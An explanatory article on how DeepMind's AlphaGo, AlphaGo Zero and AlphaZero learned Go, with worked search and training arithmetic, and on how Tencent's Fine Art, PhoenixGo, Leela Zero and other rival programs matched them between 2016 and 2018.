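# AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and how long rivals took to match them at Go

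## How AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learned Go, and whom they beat

AlphaGo is a series of computer programs that play the board game Go. DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence company that Google owns, began the project around 2014. Its programs beat the European champion in October 2015, the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, in May 2017. Two successors, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, reached a higher level without studying any human games.

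Other groups took between a few months and about two years to match DeepMind's Go programs. The range is wide partly because those programs differed so much in strength. A rival could match the version that beat Lee Sedol and still lose nearly every game to the one that beat Ke Jie.

### The game, the ranks and the ratings

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19 by 19 grid. Stones never move, but a player captures an enemy group by filling every empty point next to it. DeepMind used the Chinese rules for its evaluation games. Under these rules, players score one point at the end for each of their stones on the board and each empty point they enclose, and the higher score wins. White receives 7.5 extra points, called komi, for moving second, and the half point prevents a draw.

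When players are unequal, the weaker one takes Black and starts with extra stones on the board. The number of these handicap stones roughly measures the gap in strength, so a program that beats a champion who starts with two of them is well above human level. Learners hold kyu ranks, strong amateurs hold dan ranks, and professionals have a separate dan scale from 1 to 9.

Researchers compare programs by Elo rating, which turns a difference in points into an expected share of wins:

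$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Here $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two ratings. A lead of 200 points means winning about 76% of games, and a lead of 400 means about 91%.

### Why older programs stayed at amateur level

In principle, a computer can play Go perfectly by examining every possible continuation to the end of the game. A game with $b$ legal moves per turn and $d$ turns has about $b^d$ continuations. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) gives typical values of $b = 35$ and $d = 80$ for chess and $b = 250$ and $d = 150$ for Go, which works out to roughly $10^{123}$ sequences for chess and $10^{360}$ for Go. On an empty Go board, the first player has 362 options, the 361 points and a pass.

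Chess programs got around the problem by looking a limited number of moves ahead and then scoring the position with a formula that experts had written and tuned by hand, which gave values to things like a rook or a safe king. Nobody managed to write a successful formula of this kind for Go. All stones are alike, and the value of a group can depend on a fight that hasn't started yet on the other side of the board. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) attributes this failure to the subtlety of the game and says that programs therefore had to learn from data.

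Before AlphaGo, the best substitute for a scoring formula was Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which dates from 2006. To evaluate a position, the program finishes the game many times with quick, partly random moves and counts how often each side wins. These fast games are called rollouts. The program stores the results in a tree of continuations and spends more time on the branches that have done well. With MCTS, the leading programs, Crazy Stone and Zen, reached amateur 6 dan on the online server KGS. In 2013 Crazy Stone beat the 9-dan professional Yoshio Ishida, but it received four handicap stones.

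### AlphaGo: human games first, then self-play

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added policy and value neural networks to guide it. A policy network gives each legal move a probability, so the search can ignore most of the 250 or so options. A value network estimates who will win from a position, so the search does not have to follow every sequence of moves to the end of the game. DeepMind trained the networks in stages.

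The team first trained a 13-layer network to predict human moves, using some 29 million positions from about 160,000 games between strong amateurs on KGS. It predicted the move correctly in 57.0% of test positions, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result from other groups. They also trained a much cruder predictor for rollouts, which was right only 24.2% of the time but took 2 microseconds per move instead of 3 milliseconds.

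A copy of the policy network then trained through self-play, playing 1.28 million games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. After each batch of games, the training procedure made the winner's moves more probable and the loser's moves less probable. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the original. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program at the time, even though it did not look ahead and Pachi ran 100,000 simulations per move.

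The value network was the hardest part. When Silver and colleagues trained it on whole human games, it memorised them, with a squared error of 0.19 on games it had seen and 0.37 on games it had not. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so the network learns much less from them than from the same number of positions taken from separate games. Silver and colleagues therefore generated 30 million new self-play games and used a single position from each. The errors on seen and unseen games were then almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

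During a match, AlphaGo's search used the policy network to propose moves. It scored each new position at the edge of the search tree by averaging the value network's estimate and the result of a rollout, with equal weight. The imitation network worked better for proposing moves than the stronger self-play network. DeepMind guessed that this was because humans consider a varied handful of good moves, while self-play had pushed the network towards a single move.

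Each part added considerably to AlphaGo's strength. On one machine, the full program rated 2,890 Elo. Its rating fell to 2,416 without the value network, to 2,177 without rollouts, and to 1,517 with the policy network alone choosing moves without any search. Crazy Stone rated 1,929 on the same scale. In the same tournament, the single-machine AlphaGo won 494 of 495 even games against other programs, and it won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone when giving it four handicap stones.

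### Fan Hui, Lee Sedol and Ke Jie

The version now known as AlphaGo Fan, which ran on many machines at once, played the European champion Fan Hui on 5–9 October 2015 and won the formal match 5–0. No program had previously beaten a professional on a full-size board without a handicap. AlphaGo Fan also won three of five informal games played at a faster pace. DeepMind did not announce the result until 27 January 2016, when the paper appeared in *Nature*. Fan Hui was a 2-dan professional, well below the top players, so the match did not show that AlphaGo Fan was superhuman in the sense of consistently beating the world's best.

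Lee Sedol was a much stronger opponent, who held the top professional rank of 9 dan and had won 18 international titles. AlphaGo Lee beat him 4–1 in Seoul between 9 and 15 March 2016, losing only the fourth game. This program had larger networks than AlphaGo Fan. Its value network also learned from games the complete program had played using search, whereas AlphaGo Fan's had learned from games between policy networks playing without search. DeepMind repeated this cycle of playing and training several times, and later made it central to AlphaGo Zero.

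At the end of December 2016 an unknown account, soon renamed "Master", began playing professionals on Asian Go servers, at about ten games a day. By 4 January 2017, when DeepMind confirmed that the player was a new version of AlphaGo, it had won 60 games and lost none, with three of the wins against Ke Jie. Nearly all were fast games with 20 or 30 seconds per move, which arguably favours a computer. The same version, AlphaGo Master, beat Ke Jie 3–0 under longer time limits in Wuzhen in May 2017. DeepMind retired AlphaGo from competition after the event.

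### AlphaGo Zero: one network and a loop

On 18 October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that had started from random play. Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote on the company's site that they had removed the human games, hand-made input features, rollouts and separate value network from earlier versions. The new program used one network, a tree search and the rules of Go.

The technical account is by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. The network, written $f_\theta$, takes a position $s$ and returns two things:

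$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

The vector $\mathbf{p}$ holds 362 probabilities, one for each point and one for passing. The number $v$ lies between −1 (the player to move will surely lose) and +1 (will surely win). The symbol $\theta$ stands for all the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The network receives only the current board position, the positions from the previous seven turns, and whose turn it is. Its body is a stack of 20 or 40 residual blocks, each a pair of convolutional layers with a shortcut that adds the block's input to its output. Each layer applies 256 pattern detectors, called channels, at every point on the board.

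Training runs as a loop:

1. The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself. Before each move it runs 1,600 playouts, a playout being one pass down the search tree that ends in a network evaluation. For the first 30 moves it picks moves at random in proportion to how often the search visited them, and it mixes some noise into the network's proposals at the root, so that the games vary.
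2. For every position the program stores three items: the position $s$, the search's distribution over moves $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and the eventual result $z$, which is +1 or −1 for the player to move.
3. Meanwhile the training process draws positions at random from the latest 500,000 games and adjusts $\theta$ so that $\mathbf{p}$ comes closer to $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ and $v$ closer to $z$.
4. After every 1,000 training steps the new network plays a 400-game match against the current best. If it wins more than 55%, it takes over the production of self-play games. Otherwise the old network carries on.

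The 55% threshold reduces the chance that a new network passes by luck. A network exactly as strong as the old one would pass a 400-game test about one time in fifty.

The loop improves play because search finds better moves than the network proposes unaided. The final AlphaGo Zero rated 5,185 Elo with search and 3,055 without. Training teaches the network to propose immediately the moves that previously took 1,600 playouts to find, so the next search starts from better proposals and finds stronger moves. The game results provide an independent check on the network's estimates because the rules of Go determine who won.

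### One playout, with numbers

For every move $a$ from a position $s$, the search tree stores a prior probability $P(s,a)$, which the network supplied, a visit count $N(s,a)$, and an average value $Q(s,a)$ over all playouts that went through that move. At each step down the tree the program takes the move with the highest total of $Q$ and a bonus $U$:

$$a = \arg\max_a \big[\, Q(s,a) + U(s,a) \,\big], \qquad U(s,a) = c_{\text{puct}}\, P(s,a)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

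The sum under the root counts the visits to all moves $b$ from the same position. The constant $c_{\text{puct}}$ sets how much the program explores. AlphaGo Fan used 5, and the AlphaGo Zero paper gives no value. The bonus is large for moves that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried. It shrinks as a move's visits accumulate, so the choice then depends more on $Q$.

Take an invented position with three moves, nine earlier visits and $c_{\text{puct}} = 1$. The square root is then 3.

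| Move | $P$ | $N$ | $Q$ | $U$ | $Q+U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.250 | 0.350 |
| B | 0.30 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.225 | 0.425 |
| C | 0.20 | 1 | −0.10 | 0.300 | 0.200 |

The playout goes to B. It is now the opponent's turn, and the program applies the same rule from the opponent's side. Suppose the opponent has two replies, D and E. D has a prior of 0.6, two visits and an average of −0.30 for the opponent. E has a prior of 0.4 and no visits, so its average starts at zero. D scores −0.30 + 0.6 × √2 / 3 = −0.02, and E scores 0 + 0.4 × √2 / 1 = 0.57. The playout takes E and reaches a position not yet in the tree.

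Here the network runs once and returns priors for the moves from the new position, which the program stores for later playouts, and a value, say $v = -0.20$ for the original player, whose turn it is again. The program carries that value back up the path. E now has one visit and an average of +0.20 for the opponent. B goes from three visits to four, and its average drops from 0.20 to (3 × 0.20 − 0.20) / 4 = 0.10. After this one good reply for the opponent, the recalculated scores at the top are 0.36 for A and 0.29 for B, so the program tries A in the next playout.

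When the playouts run out, the visit counts become the move distribution:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{N(s,a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b N(s,b)^{1/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ is 1 in the opening of self-play games. Afterwards it is close to zero, so the program plays the most visited move. If the search in the example stopped here with $\tau = 1$, the counts of 5, 4 and 1 would give $\boldsymbol{\pi} = (0.5, 0.4, 0.1)$. The network had proposed (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), so the search has shifted weight from C to B.

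Training turns that shift into a lesson through the loss function, the quantity that each adjustment of the weights tries to reduce:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. If the network had given the starting position $v = 0.1$ and the player went on to win, this term would be (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. The second term multiplies each search probability by the logarithm of the network's own probability for that move, adds up the products and reverses the sign. In the example it is 0.989, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.943 if the network's probabilities matched the search probabilities exactly. The last term is the sum of the squared weights times a small constant $c$ (0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero). It discourages weights far from zero, which tend to occur when a network memorises its training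 data.

### What AlphaGo Zero achieved

DeepMind ran the loop twice. The first run used a 20-block network and lasted about three days, in which the program played 4.9 million games against itself. It overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours. At 72 hours it played the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, under the time limits of the Seoul match, and won 100–0. The second run used a 40-block network and lasted about 40 days, in which the program played about 29 million games against itself. The final program beat AlphaGo Master 89–11.

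To test how much human games helped, Silver and colleagues trained a network identical to AlphaGo Zero's on the KGS records. It predicted professionals' moves more accurately, getting 54.3% right against AlphaGo Zero's 49.0%. It also played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within a day. AlphaGo Zero also learned some things in a different order from people. Beginners learn ladders, capturing sequences that run diagonally across the board, in their first lessons, but AlphaGo Zero learned them late in its training.

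The gain came from the new network design as well as from self-play. In a separate test, DeepMind trained four network designs on the same set of self-play games. Residual blocks added over 600 Elo to the design that AlphaGo Lee had used, and merging the policy and value networks added around 600 more. AlphaGo Master had the new design and learning algorithm but kept the human games, hand-made features and rollouts, and it rated only 327 points below the final AlphaGo Zero. A rival that started from human games could therefore, in principle, have come close to AlphaGo Zero's strength.

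### What AlphaZero changed

In December 2017, Silver, Hubert and colleagues applied nearly the same algorithm to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, training a separate network for each game (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). They also simplified the algorithm in three ways that mattered to anyone trying to copy it.

AlphaZero had no test match. It kept a single network, updated it continually and always generated games with the latest weights, even if they were slightly worse than the previous ones. A Go position means the same after any of eight rotations and reflections, and AlphaGo Zero had exploited this by training on all eight versions and by randomly rotating or reflecting the board before each evaluation. AlphaZero did neither, even in Go, because chess lacks this symmetry. DeepMind had tuned AlphaGo Zero's search settings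 for Go, but AlphaZero used the same settings for all three games, apart from the amount of noise at the root.

The Go program passed AlphaGo Lee after 8 hours. Silver and colleagues report that its full training run took 34 hours and 21 million games on several thousand TPUs, Google's own AI chips, with 800 playouts per move instead of 1,600. It then beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days 60–40, winning 31 of 50 games with one colour and 29 of 50 with the other.

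AlphaZero's margin over AlphaGo Zero was modest. Sixty wins in a hundred games correspond to a lead of about 70 Elo, and two equal programs would produce a result at least as lopsided roughly one time in eighteen. The opponent was also the smaller version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for three days. *Learning to Play* reports that AlphaZero slightly outperformed AlphaGo Zero, but this holds only for the three-day version. DeepMind published no match against the 40-day version and noted that it had not repeated a training run of that length.

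### How far apart the versions were

| Program | Played on | Result | Date | Published Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 176 GPUs | 5–0 against Fan Hui | October 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 48 TPUs | 4–1 against Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4 TPUs | 60–0 online; 3–0 against Ke Jie | December 2016 to January 2017; May 2017 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 20 blocks | 4 TPUs | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee | October 2017 (published) | curve only |
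| AlphaGo Zero, 40 blocks | 4 TPUs | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master | October 2017 (published) | 5,185 |
| AlphaZero | 4 TPUs | 60–40 against 20-block AlphaGo Zero | December 2017 (published) | curve only |

The Elo ratings come from the AlphaGo Zero paper and are based on a tournament played at five seconds per move, far less time than the programs had in their public matches. The 2016 paper gave AlphaGo Fan a rating of 3,140. The hardware column covers play, not training, and GPUs are graphics processors.

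The biggest step, from AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Master, was 1,119 Elo points. A lead that large means losing about one game in 600. However, games between programs descended from one another tend to exaggerate differences in strength. Silver and colleagues acknowledged this bias and included the Fan Hui and Lee Sedol matches in the calculation to tie the scale to human players, but no human games anchor the ratings of Master or AlphaGo Zero in the same way. Master's 60–0 record is better evidence of its lead over professionals. A player who wins 60 games in a row is very probably at least 500 points stronger than the opposition, though the record sets no upper limit on the lead.

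## Tencent's Fine Art and the other company programs, 2016 to 2018

Tencent, the Chinese owner of the messaging service WeChat, began considering a Go program on 28 January 2016, the day after DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui. Just over a year later, its program, Fine Art (Jueyi in Chinese), was regularly beating world champions online. Fine Art and AlphaGo never played each other in public, so they can only be compared by their results against people and other programs.

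### From a first demo to beating champions

Yao Xing, a Tencent vice-president, sent the engineer Liu Yongsheng a message that day asking if he was confident about working on Go, and offered chess as an alternative. Liu knew little about computer Go and spent his Chinese New Year holiday reading about it. When Yao asked again on 17 February, Liu promised a demo within a month. Synced (2017), a website that covers AI research, interviewed Liu after the program's first tournament and published these dates:

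| Date | Fine Art's progress |
|---|---|
| 4 March 2016 | First demo, at about 5 kyu (intermediate amateur) |
| End of March 2016 | Official project, then called WeiGo |
| End of June 2016 | Stronger than amateur 6 dan |
| 23 August 2016 | First win against a professional, under a pseudonym on Fox Go, Tencent's own Go server |
| 4 September 2016 | Eight wins in a row against the professional Ko Reibun |
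| 2 November 2016 | Win against Jiang Weijie, a world champion |
| 19 November 2016 | One win and one loss against Ke Jie |
| 28 November 2016 | Five wins and one loss against Park Junghwan, South Korea's top player |
| From 14 February 2017 | About 90% wins against national and world champions |
| 3 March 2017 | First player to reach 10 dan on Fox Go |

A list in the forum thread *Games from 10th UEC Cup* has the same dates. The member who posted it cited Tencent's news site and Chinese Wikipedia, so the agreement makes copying mistakes unlikely but doesn't independently confirm the dates. Tencent is the only source for the months before Fine Art played in public. The later results are easier to check because Go players collected the games from the server.

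The even score with Ke Jie covers only a single day. Sigaty (2017), in *Ke Jie vs Fine Art*, reviewed their games on Fox Go and tentatively put the score at 7–1 to Ke Jie up to 10 February, then 13–0 to Fine Art from 14 February. Quartz reported that Fine Art was updated in February, before the winning streak. Luck is unlikely to explain the streak. A player with less than a 79% chance of winning each game, which corresponds to a lead of about 230 Elo, would win 13 in a row less than one time in 20.

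Fine Art's overall record doesn't show this jump. Synced reports 406 wins and 128 losses by 9 March, while the forum list has 388 wins and 121 losses by 18 March. The later total is smaller, so the two must cover different sets of games, but both give a win rate of 76%. Power (2017), in *The Power Report*, took a similar figure as a sign that Fine Art was not quite as strong as AlphaGo Master. He was probably right, though the average includes months when the program was much weaker. Winning 90% of games against champions implies a lead of about 380 Elo, less than the 500 or more suggested by Master's 60 straight wins.

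### The UEC Cup

Fine Art played its first tournament on 18 and 19 March 2017 at the Computer Go UEC Cup, an annual contest between programs held at the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo. *Tencent Throws Computing Muscle Into Go* (Synced and Yang) gives 30 entrants, while Power counts 29 programs from six countries. The entrants included Crazy Stone and Facebook's DarkForest, the previous year's runner-up. DeepMind turned down an invitation for AlphaGo, according to Yu (2017).

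Fine Art won all 11 of its games, seven on the first day and four in the knockout stage on the second. It beat the Japanese program DeepZenGo on the first day and again in the final, which lasted 196 moves. Liu thought the first 100 moves had been about even in both games and that Fine Art had won by playing better later on. A week after the tournament, both finalists beat the Japanese professional Ichiriki Ryo, then 7 dan, without a handicap. In April Fine Art won an online series against Chinese professionals 7–1, according to a forum thread started by Bohdan (2017), *FineArt against Chinese pros*.

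The finalists may not have had equal hardware. Hideki Kato, one of DeepZenGo's developers, wrote that it ran on a server with two Xeon processors and four Titan X GPUs. The organisers had previously made teams bring their own machines and limited them to 1,000 watts, but by 2017 they let teams connect to remote computers. None of the players discussing the tournament on the forum knew what hardware Fine Art used.

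### What Tencent revealed about its methods

Yu reported that 13 researchers worked on Fine Art, and Liu confirmed the number to Synced. About half developed the algorithm, and the rest worked on applying it. The team also employed the 9-dan professional Luo Xihe as a training partner.

Liu said that the architecture "more or less follows" the one in DeepMind's 2016 *Nature* paper. Like AlphaGo, Fine Art combined policy and value networks with tree search and learned from human games and self-play. Tencent claimed to have improved the accuracy of the value network and the quality of the self-play games used for training. As an example, Liu said that Fine Art handled capturing races, in which two groups each try to capture the other first, much better than many other programs. He didn't explain how the team had achieved this. The value network and training games are plausible places to look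 for gains, since DeepMind had also had the most trouble with its value network.

Tencent's publicity emphasized the professionals who played against Fine Art, and Synced asked Liu how they could contribute to a system that learns automatically. He denied that the program contained rules written by people. The professionals helped find its faults. Once Fine Art was beating ordinary players, the engineers struggled to measure its strength or see what was wrong with it, so strong players reviewed its games, identified mistakes and helped the team work out the causes. Tencent could get this help easily because it owned a server where top professionals already played.

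Liu said only two things about hardware: that Fine Art had centralised and distributed versions of similar strength, and that the distributed version used fewer resources than DeepMind had published. That leaves a wide range of possible hardware. DeepMind's published figure at the time, 176 GPUs for AlphaGo Fan, covered only play. Liu said that Tencent's cloud computing service had generated training data, but did not say how much computing time this took.

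Neither the interview nor the press coverage of the UEC Cup gives the number of processors, the size of the networks, the number of self-play games, the length of training or the cost. Yao and Liu both promised academic papers with the technical details and information about the data. Tencent kept the code private, so outsiders could study Fine Art's games but could not run the program. When another Tencent team released a Go program in May 2018, TechNode (2018) described it as China's first open-source Go AI project.

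### The version that gave champions two stones

Fine Art was giving handicaps well before January 2018. *FineArt playing on Fox with 2-4 Handicaps against 9d players* (event_horizon, July 2017) lists accounts on which the program gave two to four stones to players ranked 9-dan on the server. A few of these opponents were professionals, mostly inactive or low-rated.

Later that year a forum member called pookpooi counted the results of recent handicap games:

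| Handicap | Games counted | Fine Art's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 2 stones | 100 | 78% |
| 3 stones | 100 | 65% |
| 4 stones | 50 | 44% |

Around the same time, the then-current version of Fine Art played the UEC Cup version, giving it two stones. In *FineArt on FoxGo server (almost) unbeatable*, pookpooi took this to show that the program had gained two stones in eight months.

Tencent upgraded Fine Art again on 10 January 2018. A week later it gave Ke Jie two stones and beat him in 77 moves, according to the International Go Federation's *Two stones! Fine Art defeated Ke Jie 9P after giving two stones*. By then it had played 34 games against professionals since the upgrade, all with a two-stone handicap, and won 30. That is 88%, though with so few games the true rate could be anywhere from about 73% to 95%. Even at 73%, professionals would need more than two stones to make the games equal.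 Ke Jie, however, judged Fine Art about as strong as he was when it gave him two stones.

The upgrade came twelve weeks after DeepMind published the AlphaGo Zero paper. Engineers elsewhere in Tencent were building a program from that paper at the time, and Fine Art's developers could have used it too. But the paper cannot explain the handicaps Fine Art was already giving in July 2017, three months before the paper was published.

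A two-stone handicap is also a smaller advantage if White receives komi, which White normally gives up in handicap games. In November 2018 the professional Li Qincheng beat Fine Art with two stones, and players discussing the game in *Li Qincheng beats FineArt taking 2 stones in TWT* (2018) noticed that White had apparently still received komi. Komi compensates for Black's first stone, so Black had only one effective handicap stone, as one player pointed out. The federation's report on the Ke Jie game doesn't mention komi. If Tencent used the same terms in January, the 30 wins show a smaller margin than "two stones" suggests, though still a large one against professionals.

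### What fast online games can show

Most of the evidence for Fine Art's strength comes from games on Fox Go, many of which were fast. Short time limits favour programs, which can run many playouts in a few seconds, while a person without time to read out a fight must rely on instinct and will sometimes blunder. Professionals may also try less hard online, where no title is at stake, or use the games to experiment. Tencent could change the program between games without saying so, which is why Sigaty had to ask whether there had been an update in February.

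Fast play is a weaker explanation for the handicap results of late 2017. Most of the games that pookpooi counted gave each player 20 to 60 minutes, followed by three to ten periods of 60 seconds. This is less time than in a major title match, but enough for careful reading. The results are hard to interpret because a 9-dan rank on the server, where the opponents played, is not the same as a professional 9 dan.

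Online play also has the advantage of more games and more opponents than a formal match. AlphaGo Lee's reputation rests on five games against one man. By March 2017 Fine Art had played more than 500 games against over 100 well-known players, enough to make luck unimportant in its overall record. That record supports the conclusion that Fine Art was superhuman in fast games from February 2017. It is weaker evidence of how Fine Art would have done against the same champions with several hours per player.

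According to the American Go E-Journal, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, gave a more cautious estimate of his rivals in May 2017, putting Fine Art and DeepZenGo at around 9-dan level, which would make them equal to top professionals. That was about right for DeepZenGo but seems too low for Fine Art, given its run of wins against Ke Jie.

### DeepZenGo, CGI and the 2017 tournament in Ordos

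DeepZenGo grew out of Zen, a commercial program by the Japanese programmer Yoji Ojima that had been one of the strongest before AlphaGo. In March 2016 Zen still needed three handicap stones to beat the veteran professional Kobayashi Koichi. Ojima and Kato then added deep learning, with help from the Matsuo Lab at the University of Tokyo. In November the new program played the veteran champion Cho Chikun without a handicap and lost 2–1.

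In March 2017 DeepZenGo entered the World Go Championship, a four-player event with one representative each from China, South Korea and Japan. *World Go Championship 2017* records that it lost to Park Junghwan and Mi Yuting but beat Iyama Yuta. By late 2017 it led Park 4–1 in online games, according to a count in the *DeepZenGo thread*. The faster pace online and the program's months of further development may both have contributed to the difference.

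CGI came from National Chiao Tung University in Taiwan. It was already playing professionals in July 2016, when the engineering association IEEE (2016) advertised an event with CGI, Zen and DarkForest at a conference in Vancouver.

Fine Art, DeepZenGo and CGI were among the twelve programs at the first World AI Go Open, held in Ordos, Inner Mongolia, China, on 16 and 17 August 2017. After five preliminary rounds, CGI had five wins, including victories over Fine Art and DeepZenGo. Fine Art had four wins and DeepZenGo had three, according to members posting in a forum thread started by kris (2017), *The 1st World AI Go Open 2017*. In the knockout stage, DeepZenGo beat Fine Art in the semifinal and CGI in the final.

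Power (2017), in *Power Report (2)*, confirms that DeepZenGo won and adds that Kato had changed some of its settings after its losses in the preliminaries. Gong and Guo, in *China comes second in first World AI Go Open*, report that in the close final, CGI captured ten of DeepZenGo's stones and most spectators thought it was ahead in the first half of the game, until it made a serious mistake at move 203. DeepZenGo then played the Chinese professional Kong Jie, who could choose one of the other programs to advise him. The American Go E-Journal's *DeepZenGo wins all-AI go competition* (2017) reports that he picked CGI over Fine Art and lost.

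The result doesn't show that DeepZenGo was the best of the three. Wu Yicheng, who developed CGI, said after the final that Fine Art was definitely the strongest, and Fine Art's record against DeepZenGo supports him. Fine Art had beaten DeepZenGo twice at the UEC Cup and once in the Ordos preliminaries, and it won again in December in the final of the AI Ryusei, another computer tournament. A short knockout is also an unreliable test of strength, because a program that wins 70% of its games against every opponent has only about a one in three chance of winning three rounds in a row.

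Power suggested that DeepZenGo could claim to be the world's top program now that AlphaGo had retired. No program held such a position for long:

| Tournament | Date | Winner | Others in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| UEC Cup, Tokyo | March 2017 | Fine Art | DeepZenGo (second), Crazy Stone, DarkForest |
| World AI Go Open, Ordos | August 2017 | DeepZenGo | CGI (second), Fine Art |
| AI Ryusei | December 2017 | Fine Art | DeepZenGo (second) |
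| World AI Go Tournament, Fuzhou | April 2018 | PhoenixGo | Fine Art, Leela Zero |
| World AI Go Open, Nanning | August 2018 | Golaxy | Programs from China, the United States, Japan and South Korea |

### Golaxy and PhoenixGo

Golaxy was a Chinese program backed by the Beijing investment firm NCF Group. It launched on 12 April 2018 and won 28 of 30 games against leading professionals, including one against Park Junghwan, then ranked first in the world. On 27 April it beat Ke Jie in Fuzhou, according to Sixth Tone's *Top Go Player Ke Jie Loses to Made-in-China AI* (2018). Other programs had already beaten him by then, and the Chinese national team had chosen Fine Art as its official training program that week.

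Golaxy's chairman, Jin Xing, said the program could reach AlphaGo's level from fewer games. That would have been a significant advance, but he gave no figures to check the claim. He also said the program could keep playing for a larger win once it was ahead, which he described as going well beyond AlphaGo's approach.

PhoenixGo is more informative because its developers named the source of their method and released the result. Several engineers on WeChat's machine translation team built it alongside their main work, following the AlphaGo Zero paper. According to 李 and 路, in *微信团队开源围棋AI技术PhoenixGo,复现AlphaGo Zero论文*, the engineers generated the self-play games on WeChat servers when these would otherwise have been idle, and made several changes to speed up training. BestHub's *How PhoenixGo Turned AlphaGo Zero into a Champion AI Using Cloud Resources* says there were thousands of servers, with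 ordinary processors (CPUs) rather than GPUs.

PhoenixGo was playing professionals on Fox Go by the end of January 2018, a little over three months after DeepMind published the paper. By the end of April it had won more than 200 games in a row there against professionals, other programs and amateurs. *Spatial Average Pooling for Computer Go* notes that it then won the tournament in Fuzhou, where it defeated Fine Art and the volunteer project Leela Zero. On that occasion, at least, a handful of translation engineers at Tencent had beaten the company's dedicated Go team. The record doesn't show which version of Fine Art took part or what hardware it ran on.

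The engineers published PhoenixGo on 11 May 2018. *PhoenixGo* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) included the playing program and the weights of a trained 20-block network. TechNode reported that it could play at professional level on a single GPU, so people with an ordinary gaming computer could use a strong Go program at home. Repeating the training was harder because, as BestHub's account acknowledges, most people had no access to computing on the scale of WeChat's idle servers.

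## Leela Zero: repeating AlphaGo Zero on volunteers' computers

PhoenixGo's engineers could use thousands of idle WeChat servers. Gian-Carlo Pascutto, a Belgian electronics engineer, tried to repeat the same DeepMind experiment as a hobby and had to ask the public for computing power. He published his program, Leela Zero, on 25 October 2017, one week after the AlphaGo Zero paper. Go players were discussing it early that morning, European time, in the forum thread *Leela-zero project* (2017).

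Pascutto had already written Deep Sjeng, which won two world computer chess championships, and Leela, a Go program that learned from the games of strong players. He was a weak Go player himself. In the European Go Federation's interview *Gian-Carlo Pascutto* (2018), he guessed that he had been about 15 to 20 kyu when he last played, almost 20 years earlier.

### Code without weights

In a mailing-list post signed GCP, Pascutto called AlphaGo Zero's training procedure "not very complicated at all", which helps explain how he had working code within a week. The code contained the tree search and the instructions for running a network of DeepMind's design, but no trained network. According to its README, the instructions that come with the code, Leela Zero is "a fairly faithful reimplementation", but users still need the network's weights.

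Leela Zero reads its network's weights, about 47 million of them in the project's largest networks, from a separate text file. That file contains everything the program knows about Go beyond the rules. If the weights are random, the network proposes random moves and misjudges who is winning, so the search has no useful guidance. According to the README, anyone who put AlphaGo Zero's weights into the program and ran it on a few TPUs would have a player about as strong as DeepMind's, and even on a good graphics card it would be far stronger than the best humans. DeepMind never released the weights, so Pascutto had to produce his own.

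He made one small correction to DeepMind's design. AlphaGo Zero's network takes 17 grids of ones and zeros as input. The last grid is all ones if Black is to move and all zeros if White is. The network treats everything beyond the edge of the board as zeros, so a grid full of ones makes the edge visible, but only on Black's turn. Leela Zero adds an eighteenth grid that is all ones on White's turn.

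Otherwise Pascutto copied the method closely, although he didn't think it was necessarily the best. He said in the forum thread *Announcing lczero* that he wanted to avoid endless discussions about which improvements to adopt, since the project could not repeat the whole training run to test each one. He also deliberately left out human games. He told Xinhua in *One man's Go program looks to remake AlphaGo Zero* (2018) that this would show where the program's choices matched those of the best players, and that the differences should interest those players.

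### The 1,700-year estimate

Before publishing the code, Pascutto worked out how long the training would take on an ordinary computer. *Zero performance* (Pascutto, 2017), a discussion on the computer Go mailing list, reports a test of a rebuilt 40-block network on a GTX 1080 Ti, then one of the fastest consumer graphics cards. The card took 93 seconds to evaluate 2,000 batches of eight positions.

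With AlphaGo Zero's 1,600 playouts per move and one network evaluation for each, a move takes 200 batches:

$$\frac{1600}{8} \times \frac{93\text{ s}}{2000} = 9.3\text{ s}$$

DeepMind reported 0.4 seconds. Pascutto guessed that an average game lasted 200 moves, so one game would take his card 31 minutes. DeepMind's 40-day run had produced 29 million games:

$$9.3\text{ s} \times 200 \times 29{,}000{,}000 \approx 5.4 \times 10^{10}\text{ s} \approx 1{,}700\text{ years}$$

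The arithmetic is right, but Pascutto suspected that he had misunderstood something. His first estimate had been only seven years, because the paper mentioned 64 GPUs, and 40 days on 64 GPUs is about seven years on one. He asked the other members of the list to tell him that he had missed a factor of 100. One of them pointed him to an online estimate that DeepMind had used thousands of TPUs, and he agreed that this made more sense. The 64 GPUs had trained the network, while a much larger set of machines played the games.

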